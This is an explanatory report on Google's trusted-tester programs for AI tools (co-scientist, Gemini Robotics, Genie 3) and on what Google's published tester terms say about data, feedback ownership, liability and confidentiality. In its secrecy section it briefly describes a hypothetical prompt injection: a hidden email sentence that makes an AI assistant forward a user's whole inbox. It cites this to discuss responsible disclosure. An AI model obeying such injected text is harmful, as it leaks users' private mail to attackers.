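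Google widened access to the co-scientist at its 2026 developer conference. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias announced Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool built with the co-scientist, and said Google would gradually admit people who registered their interest. Companies and public bodies, including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science business and the US national laboratories, were already using the co-scientist in a private preview. *Nature* published the research paper on the system the same day as the announcement. Google Cloud now documents the co-scientist much like any other business product, in *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*.

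The testers had become a larger and more varied group. Kohli and Matias described a "trusted tester community" of PhD students, industry researchers and Nobel laureates who try the systems on difficult real problems. This mixture is useful because a laureate may quickly recognize an old idea, and a student is more likely to notice that a proposed experiment needs equipment the laboratory doesn't have.

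### From a question to a laboratory result

Google's researchers and their partners have tested some of the co-scientist's proposals in the laboratory, in work on drug targets, new uses for existing drugs and antimicrobial resistance. Stanford University has worked with Google on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. An invented example from that field shows what laboratory work can add and why people can disagree about how much the AI discovered.

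Suppose a liver specialist asks which existing drugs might slow liver scarring. The system proposes 30 and gives the top rank to a cancer drug that blocks a protein active in scar-forming cells. It cites papers on the protein and on the drug, and suggests testing the drug on human liver cells.

The specialist grows the cells in dishes and adds a chemical signal that makes them produce scar tissue. Some dishes get the cancer drug being tested, some get a drug already known to reduce scarring, and others get no drug. After a few days, the cells given the cancer drug have produced half as much scar protein as the untreated ones. Because dead cells also stop producing scar protein, the specialist has to check that the drug has not simply poisoned them. Very few chatbot users would think to do that check, and even fewer would be able to.

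If the cells are healthy, the hypothesis has passed its first test, but a drug that works in a dish may still fail in a patient or cause serious side effects.

The specialist must also work out whether the idea was new. Another group might have proposed the same drug in the last paragraph of an old paper, in which case the system has done a good literature search. It might instead have combined two papers, one on the protein and one on the drug, that nobody had read together, which is more impressive and is how a lot of human discovery works. The idea would be newest if nothing published pointed towards it, but this is very hard to establish for a system trained on so much text. Two scientists could therefore accept the same laboratory result and still disagree about whether the AI had a new idea.

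A laboratory with unpublished results can run a cleaner test by asking the system a question those results answer, because the system cannot look them up. But the laboratory's earlier papers may contain hints, and the wording of the question can give away the result.

Kohli and Matias wrote that the new tool's claims are "deeply verified" and come with clickable citations. Citations are a sensible response to the weak fact-checking of 2025. But they can only support what is already known, so they can't confirm that the cancer drug will work on the liver if nobody has tried it.

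Successes are also more likely than failures to become public. A researcher whose AI-suggested drug works can write a paper about it, perhaps with Google, while one who receives 30 dull suggestions will probably go back to other work. Kohli and Matias said that Google was collaborating with over 100 institutions to validate its science tools, and named three of them. Even if each institution had tested one hypothesis and only five had worked, Google would have had plenty of good examples to choose from. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many of its ideas scientists had tested and how many had failed.

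### What Boston Dynamics found in a factory

The robot makers that test Google's models provide the best-documented example of a tester changing a model. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) introduced two models on 12 March 2025. Gemini Robotics turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Gemini Robotics-ER (short for "embodied reasoning") works out where things are and plans what to do, and leaves the movements to other software.

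Google gave the planning model to trusted testers including Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools, to "guide the future" of the model. It also formed a closer partnership with Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo. By June 2025, others could join a waitlist. That month, *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) presented the four companies' work as examples of what the technology could do. The program had more than 60 testers by the time of the next version, according to *DeepMind Release Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for Embodied Reasoning*, an automated news summary from Briefly.

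Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot that patrols factories and photographs equipment. Factories have many pressure gauges, thermometers and small windows that show liquid levels, and someone has to keep reading them. Graesser and Xu (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google discovered instrument reading as a use for its robot model through its work with Boston Dynamics. Someone trying the model at home would have been unlikely to suggest this use.

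To read a gauge, the model zooms in on the dial, marks the positions of the needle and the nearest numbers, and runs a short program to work out the proportions. If the needle is three-tenths of the way from 40 to 60, for example, the reading is 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 46. The model must also read the unit and, on some gauges, a second needle that gives another decimal place.

Version 1.5 of the planning model read instruments correctly 23% of the time. Version 1.6, which Google released in April 2026, did so 86% of the time, or 93% when it could zoom in and run programs.

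Boston Dynamics probably deserves credit for the idea, but not for all of the improvement. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, scored 67% on the same test, so much of the gain seems to have come from better Gemini models. Google had also shown Gemini 2.5 reading a gauge in June 2025, though Boston Dynamics had been a tester for three months by then and may already have raised the subject. Still, Google identified the tester, the task and the before-and-after scores, which it did not do for Bard, Ultra or Astra.

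The testers also influenced how Google measures its models. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) reports that real tasks from the tester program inspired some of the tests used. Such tests are better than ones based on invented tasks, but a good score is more informative for companies whose work resembles the testers' work, because a model that has learned to inspect breweries may be much worse at helping in a care home.

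### Testers with something to sell

Boston Dynamics has had a commercial interest in the model it was judging. According to an article reproduced in its *Media Coverage*, the company shipped software updates for Spot in 2025 that use Gemini Robotics-ER, and its customers include the brewer AB InBev and the tyre maker Michelin. Marco da Silva, who runs the Spot business, endorsed the model in Google's announcement of version 1.6. Boston Dynamics was also promoting its own robot when it called instructing Spot in plain language a "huge timesaver".

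A commercial interest can also make a tester more careful. If Spot reports normal pressure when a boiler is about to burst, the customer will blame Boston Dynamics first, so the company has a strong reason to find such mistakes and tell Google about them, but little reason to tell anyone else.

Some testers have since become data suppliers too. TechSpot reported that information from Boston Dynamics' robots will help refine Gemini. Agile Robots has become a research partner of Google DeepMind, and The Robot Report quotes a similar plan to improve the system with data from robots at work, subject to agreed rules on data and security. This data may be worth more to Google than written comments, because Google has no large fleet of factory robots of its own.

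### Why the planning model came out first

Google made version 1.5 of the planning model available to all developers on 25 September 2025, a little over six months after announcing the first testers. The models that move the robot have stayed restricted for much longer.

Google gave its clearest explanation for restricting access in June 2025, when it introduced a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot itself and needs no internet connection. Parada wrote in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* that Google was limiting the model to selected testers to understand its "usage and safety profile" and gather feedback. This is sensible because Google presumably cannot watch or switch off an offline robot as easily as a chatbot. Developers could also teach the model new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations, and it might then behave differently from the version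 Google had evaluated.

The order of release makes sense for safety more generally. A planning model's bad plan has to pass through other software before the robot moves, and the developer can limit what that software will do. In its own experiment, Boston Dynamics let Gemini use only a short list of actions, such as walking between locations, taking pictures and grasping objects, so the model could not make Spot do anything else. A model that controls the motors directly has fewer such barriers, though Google also connects it to conventional safety controls.

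Robot makers can test those controls far better than consumers because they can measure how hard an arm pushes, put a dummy in its way and cut the power. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics told TechSpot that "even the little ones can be dangerous". Byrne and Xia made developers responsible for emergency stops, collision avoidance and risk assessments, and warned that the model's own safeguards could not replace those measures.

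In July 2026 Google released a second generation of the models and again divided access to them. Developers could use the planning model, while the two action models went to early-access partners (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). By then Google was working with more than 100 trusted testers, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026). Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 was still limited to "a select group of trusted testers", according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

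*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that the new planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it continue only once the area was clear. Among the less reassuring results, the model watched videos of tasks and correctly identified which fifth of the job the robot had reached 57.4% of the time.

The action models also fail often, which may be another reason, besides safety, that they are still restricted. The Next Web reported that the system unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but tied a rubbish bag in only 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. A robotics company, unlike a household, can learn from those failures and help to fix them.

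Google announced another version on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) described it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. At the start of December, more than 20 months after the first announcement, Google DeepMind was still asking people who wanted to test the models to join a waitlist (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

### Genie 3 and its academics and creators

Google was vaguer about the testers of Genie 3, which it announced on 5 August 2025. Genie 3 is a world model, a system that predicts how an environment will change and how actions will affect it. A user might type a description of a canyon in Iceland and then fly through it as if in a video game. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explained in *Genie 3* that the model generates 24 frames a second, each based on earlier frames and the user's actions. When the user turns back to something, the model must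 reproduce it from its visual memory, which goes back about a minute.

Google also wants to train AI agents in these worlds. A robot could practise in thousands of simulated warehouses before it entered a real one, provided that the simulated objects behaved like real ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that the model had trouble simulating several independent characters at once and could not reproduce real places accurately.

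The first outsiders were "a small cohort of academics and creators". Google did not say how many there were or how it had chosen them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that such an open-ended, real-time system created new safety challenges, and that early access would help Google understand the risks and how to reduce them. They did not name any specific risks. One plausible risk is that a user who can walk anywhere and change the scene may reach something nasty that a filter could not have caught by checking the written request before the model started.

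Choosing both academics and creative professionals as testers was a good way to get different complaints. An academic who trains agents could notice that objects pass through one another, which would ruin an experiment but might not bother someone exploring for fun. A film-maker or game designer would care more about whether a character looked the same from one minute to the next.

Google has published little about what the trusted testers found. On 29 January 2026, almost six months after the preview began, it opened a web app called Project Genie to adult US subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) says that the testers had created impressive worlds and "uncovered entirely new ways to use it", but does not describe any of these uses. It also does not address the safety questions that Google had given as a reason for the preview.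 Its list of known faults covers unrealistic physics, worlds that do not match the prompt and characters that respond slowly.

Google still wanted to learn how people would use the technology. *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* (Bellan, 2026) described the wider release as part of an effort to gather user feedback, and Google's *Ask a Techspert* mentioned plans to expand access further.

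The version subscribers got lacked some of what Google had shown in August. Google limited their worlds to 60 seconds, although Genie 3 could keep one going for several minutes, and left out the ability to change the weather or add a character partway through. Google did not say whether it made these cuts for safety, to save computing power or because the features were unfinished. A researcher who wants an agent to learn a long task would still need the fuller version.

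## What testers agree to in Google's published terms

Google has published little about what testers of Gemini Ultra, Project Astra or Genie 3 found. Testers can share their findings themselves only if the terms they accepted allow it. Those terms also determine what Google can do with the prompts and recordings testers submit, which sometimes contain other people's private details.

Google's terms for testers vary by product. It has published about a dozen agreements and privacy notices, and they conflict on some basic points. In one, users promise never to enter anyone's name, while another lets companies submit personal data if they have obtained any consent the law requires.

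### Which terms are public

People who signed up for AI Test Kitchen in 2022 had to accept a consent form, which ZDNet quoted in part. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) date from 14 March 2023, a week before Bard's waitlist opened. They applied to any Google service that referred to them. In May 2024 Google moved its AI rules into its general terms of service and kept the separate document only for business partners whose signed agreements mention it.

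Google's undated *Privacy Notice* for one of its Google Labs sites, where people try experimental AI tools, still gives an email address named after AI Test Kitchen. A newer notice, effective 19 May 2026, covers Flow, a tool for making images and videos (Google, 2026).

Developers accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March 2026. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists 15 earlier versions from May 2023 to October 2025. One is dated the day Google announced the private preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

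More terms apply to business customers. The Google Cloud service terms include a section on products that are not yet generally available, whether Google labels them "Early Access", "Preview" or "Experimental". Google last revised that section on 29 May 2026, according to its change log. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* set stricter rules for AI products. The current version is undated, but it mentions a robot model that came out in July 2026.

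Google also has agreements written specifically for testers:

- The Workspace Trusted Tester Agreement, for Google's email and office software, is undated and takes effect when the tester clicks "Submit".
- The Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, which Google apparently last changed in January 2023, covers companies that apply to try unreleased cloud and office products.
- The terms of the Gemini for Google Cloud Trusted Tester Program, which Google (2024) dated 27 March 2024, cover customers who let the company learn from their use of its AI assistants.

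Some testers accept further agreements. People who sign up with Google Labs promise to give "honest and constructive feedback" and to follow a separate program agreement. Google's *GCF IAM Trusted Tester Sign-up Form*, for a cloud feature unrelated to AI, sends applicants to another form to sign a "GCP Trusted Tester Agreement". Customers have evidently signed different versions of such terms, because Google's opt-out form, *Trusted Tester Program*, refers them to a numbered section "or the applicable equivalent section in your TTP terms".

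Google's announcements of Ultra, Deep Think, Astra and Mariner did not specify what their testers signed. The published terms are a reasonable guide to how Google usually treats testers, but they can't establish what a particular Ultra tester was free to say.

### What testers must not do

Users of the Gemini API must be at least 18, as the 2023 consumer terms also required. Companies apply to test pre-release cloud products, and Google chooses which applicants to accept at its sole discretion. When Google invited cloud customers to try a feature that connects its models to Google Search, it warned that anyone who later withdrew from the preview terms would lose access to the feature.

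Developers may not use the Gemini API to build competing models or try to bypass its safety features, and the 2023 consumer terms had similar bans. Like AI Test Kitchen's content rules, the ban on bypassing safety features stops ordinary testers from checking how well the filters work. Google could not reasonably let everyone attack the filters, so it leaves this work to people it has authorized, such as the specialists who attacked Deep Think's safeguards.

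Google also tries to keep its AI out of work where mistakes could do the most harm. Under the API terms, developers may not use its models in clinical practice or its robot models in safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport. Robot makers operate their machines at their own risk. Developers are also solely responsible for what their AI agents do, and must not automatically bypass requests for human confirmation. For example, they may not use a script that always clicks "yes" on a purchase check like Mariner's.

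In the pre-release program, Google limits government customers to test data unless it authorises other data. An American hospital needs Google's written consent before it puts patients' health information into a test product. The hospitals that tried Med-PaLM 2 presumably had that consent or a separate contract.

Google has loosened some limits. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from using anything labelled "Preview" in production, meaning in a working product with real users. The 2026 version has no such sentence. Google now leaves major models in preview for months, so the old rule would have kept developers from building much with them.

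### Who owns the feedback

Google does not pay Workspace testers or require them to give feedback. Any feedback they give must be truthful, accurate and their own, and it becomes Google's property. Where the law does not allow that, the tester must grant Google other rights, such as an exclusive and permanent licence. Testers also waive their moral rights, which include an author's right to be named. They keep any software they write to work with the product.

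The ownership clause makes sense for suggestions, because Google doesn't want a lawsuit over who invented a feature that it added after a tester proposed it. But the clause covers "anything you choose to submit", which on a strict reading includes a tester's own short story, attached to show how badly the software summarised it.

Gemini API users get a better deal, because Google does not claim ownership of what the model generates for them.

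### Training, human readers and deletion

Google does not normally train AI on its cloud customers' data without their permission or instruction, according to a reply in *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Testers often give that permission when they join a program.

Customers who opted into the 2024 Gemini program let Google use their prompts and the model's answers to diagnose faults and check performance. Google could also use the data to develop its products more generally, but only if it was aggregated, de-identified or pseudonymised (with codes in place of names). The pre-release agreement is much broader. It lets Google use whatever a company and its staff put through a test product, including personal data, to improve that product and any other Google products used with it.

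How Google may use data from the Gemini API depends mainly on whether the developer pays. When developers use the API for free, Google may use their prompts and the answers to develop its products, and human reviewers may read them after Google has disconnected them from the developer's account. When developers pay, Google does not use this material to improve its products. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain get the same protection even when they pay nothing.

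On the Labs site, Google keeps a user's history for up to 18 months by default, and human reviewers read it. Users can delete their history or turn it off, though Google still stores each interaction for up to 72 hours. Google separately keeps anything a reviewer has already seen for up to 18 months, even if the user deletes their history. In Flow, Google stores prompts, uploads and results until the user deletes them. Flow users can also stop Google from using their data for product improvement, which the older notice does not offer as a separate option. For experimental features in Workspace, Google may keep reviewed copies for up to four years.

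Under the pre-release agreement, Google can keep data for even longer. Customers who have accepted Google's standard data processing terms lose their usual right to have data deleted during the contract, and Google deletes their test data only when their main cloud agreement ends. Google could therefore keep data from a three-week test for ten years if the company remained a customer that long.

In the table below, the consumer column combines the 2023 terms with the Labs and Flow notices. The cloud column combines the service terms, the AI preview terms, the pre-release agreement and the 2024 Gemini program.

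| Clause | Consumer experiments | Cloud products before general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Adults | Customers; Google chooses who joins the pre-release program |
| Other people's details | Forbidden in 2023 | Ruled out by most terms, but allowed by the pre-release agreement with any required consent |
| Secrecy | No clause | Output is secret in some AI previews; the pre-release agreement binds both sides |
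| Use to improve Google's products | Yes, by default | Yes in the pre-release program; by opt-in in the Gemini program |
| Human review | Yes, after Google disconnects the material from the account | Not mentioned in the two program agreements |
| Longest storage | Flow prompts, uploads and results, until the user deletes them; reviewed copies, 18 months | Test data, until the cloud contract ends; de-identified data, forever |
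| What the tester can delete | Their own history, but not reviewed copies | In the Gemini program, data that Google has not de-identified; in the pre-release program, usually nothing until the contract ends |
| Limits on use | No bypassing of safety features | Evaluation only in some AI previews |
| Warranty | A warning that answers may be wrong or offensive | None |
| Ending access | Not covered | Either side can end it |

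### A neighbour's heart operation

Suppose a tester called Maya records a conversation with her neighbour Tom, who mentions his phone number and the date of his heart operation. She asks a Google AI tool to summarise the recording, or a transcript if the tool accepts only text. Tom doesn't know about any of this.

The AI Test Kitchen consent form, as quoted by ZDNet, included the line "I will not include any personal information about myself or others". Testers who entered such information anyway could delete it while the demo was open. Once they closed the demo, Google stored their data in a way that no longer showed who had provided it, so it could not carry out deletion requests.

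That protected Maya much better than Tom, because removing her identity from the record leaves his name, phone number and operation in the text.

The Labs site has the same weakness. A reviewer would not know that Maya had submitted the conversation but could read everything in it about Tom. If she deleted her history the next day, Google could still keep a copy that a reviewer had seen. The notice does not mention any way for her to check whether such a copy exists.

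When someone in Los Angeles uses the free Gemini API, Google can use the conversation to develop its products and show it to reviewers. In its terms, Google tells users not to submit personal information, but it sets no general time limit on storage and describes no way to delete a prompt after sending it. For paid accounts, Google logs conversations for "a limited period of time" to detect abuse, but doesn't specify how long.

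Suppose Maya works for an insurer that has early access to a cloud product. Under the service terms, the insurer is not to process personal data with it. If Maya does so anyway, Google's usual data processing terms do not apply unless Google has said otherwise, so Tom could have less protection than if she had used a finished product. In the 2024 Gemini program, the insurer could opt out, in which case Google would begin deleting the conversation but could keep a de-identified version forever.

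Under the pre-release agreement, Maya could submit the conversation if the insurer had obtained any consent it needed from Tom. Google could then use the conversation for development and would normally keep it until the insurer's cloud contract ended.

Under the Workspace agreement, Google would own whatever Maya submitted, though she could not give away Tom's rights. If Tom sued Google over her use of the product, she would have to cover Google's losses.

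Tom has the most at stake and the least control. The Labs notice mentions requests to remove content under Google's policies or the law, but he would have to know the recording exists before he could make one. Products that use cameras and microphones make such accidents more likely. Google's privacy notice for the Gemini apps (2026) lists audio, video and shared screens from Gemini Live among the data the company collects, and a camera can easily record a neighbour.

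### What Google owes a tester

Google provides its test products "as is" and limits what testers can claim if something goes wrong. For Workspace testers, the limit is $100 or the monetary value of their feedback, whichever is less. Since Google pays nothing for feedback, it could argue that the value is zero. The limit does not apply to damage Google causes intentionally.

For pre-release cloud products, Google limits its liability to $25,000 or the customer's usual contractual limit, whichever is lower, with exceptions such as deaths caused by negligence. Under the pre-release agreement, customers outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland cannot claim damages. If they are unhappy with a test product, they can only leave the program.

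These limits are reasonable when a free trial of an office program loses a draft, but they would be much harder to defend for a product that can spend a tester's money.

Google can suspend a Workspace tester at any time, and either side can end the agreement immediately, so a tester who depends on early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In the pre-release program, Google promises to explain a suspension if reasonably practicable.

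### Whether testers can publish a fault

Workspace testers generally can't publish the faults they find, because Google treats both the information it provides and the tester's own feedback as confidential. Information that is public, or that the tester already knew or lawfully learned elsewhere, is exempt. The duty of secrecy continues indefinitely after the tester leaves. The Workspace agreement imposes no matching duty on Google, whereas the pre-release agreement makes confidentiality mutual.

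In some AI previews, cloud customers may not show the model's output to anyone outside their company unless Google gives written permission. Without that permission, they cannot share a faulty answer, which is the most convincing evidence of a fault. Google exempts paid previews and a list of named models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its main AI platform for businesses. The ban therefore applies mainly to free or more restricted previews, which the public already knows least about.

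Customers have more freedom to publish test scores. Google lets them benchmark its cloud services and publish the results if they include everything needed to repeat the tests. In return, customers must let Google test their public products and publish what it finds. They cannot have an outside laboratory run the tests for them.

This permission probably extends to previews, because Google generally applies its rules for finished services to unfinished ones. If so, a bank testing a restricted preview model could publish 100 questions about loans and report that the model got 70 right, but it could not print the 30 wrong answers. Readers would not know whether the model had made rounding errors or told people to stop paying their mortgages, and nobody without access to the preview could repeat the test.

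The Gemini API terms and the 2023 consumer terms contain no secrecy clause. Simon Willison and Dan Shipper both wrote openly about Gemini 1.5 Pro while it was in private preview, and Demis Hassabis shared a post by another early user. But anyone who found a fault by bypassing a safety feature could not describe it without admitting that they had broken the terms.

### When secrecy is justified

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a security flaw that Google has not yet fixed. For example, a tester might discover that a hidden sentence in an email makes an AI assistant forward the user's whole inbox. If the tester posts the sentence immediately, attackers can use it on every other tester before Google can respond.

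Some confidentiality is also reasonable for unfinished products. A screenshot of a ridiculous answer can circulate for years after Google has fixed the fault, and testers may be franker when they know their complaints will stay private. If every early fault became news, Google might let in fewer outsiders and so get less criticism of any kind.

Secrecy makes the public record one-sided. Google published praise from a dozen customers for Gemini 4 Argon and can do the same for any product, while a tester bound by a secrecy agreement may have to keep quiet about a bad experience. A hospital or school deciding whether to buy the product then hears mostly from satisfied testers.

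Secrecy can also hide what Google knew. If a fault survives until launch, anyone can find it, and the exception for public information would let a Workspace tester discuss it. But the tester's report would remain confidential, so they could not reveal that they had warned Google months earlier. The public learned of such warnings about Bard only because employees spoke to Bloomberg and it obtained internal documents.

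It is also unclear whether a tester may warn a regulator. The Workspace agreement requires testers to tell Google immediately if the law compels them to disclose something confidential. It has no explicit exception for voluntary reports, though whistleblower laws may protect such reports.

The security argument justifies delaying publication, but not banning it permanently. Security researchers often give a company a deadline to fix a flaw and publish the details afterwards. Google could likewise let testers publish once it has fixed a fault, or after a set number of months if it hasn't. Publication would cause Google some embarrassment, but attackers would gain little from a flaw that no longer works. But detailed help with a biological weapon stays dangerous after the model has stopped giving it, so testers could report how often the model helped without publishing its answers.
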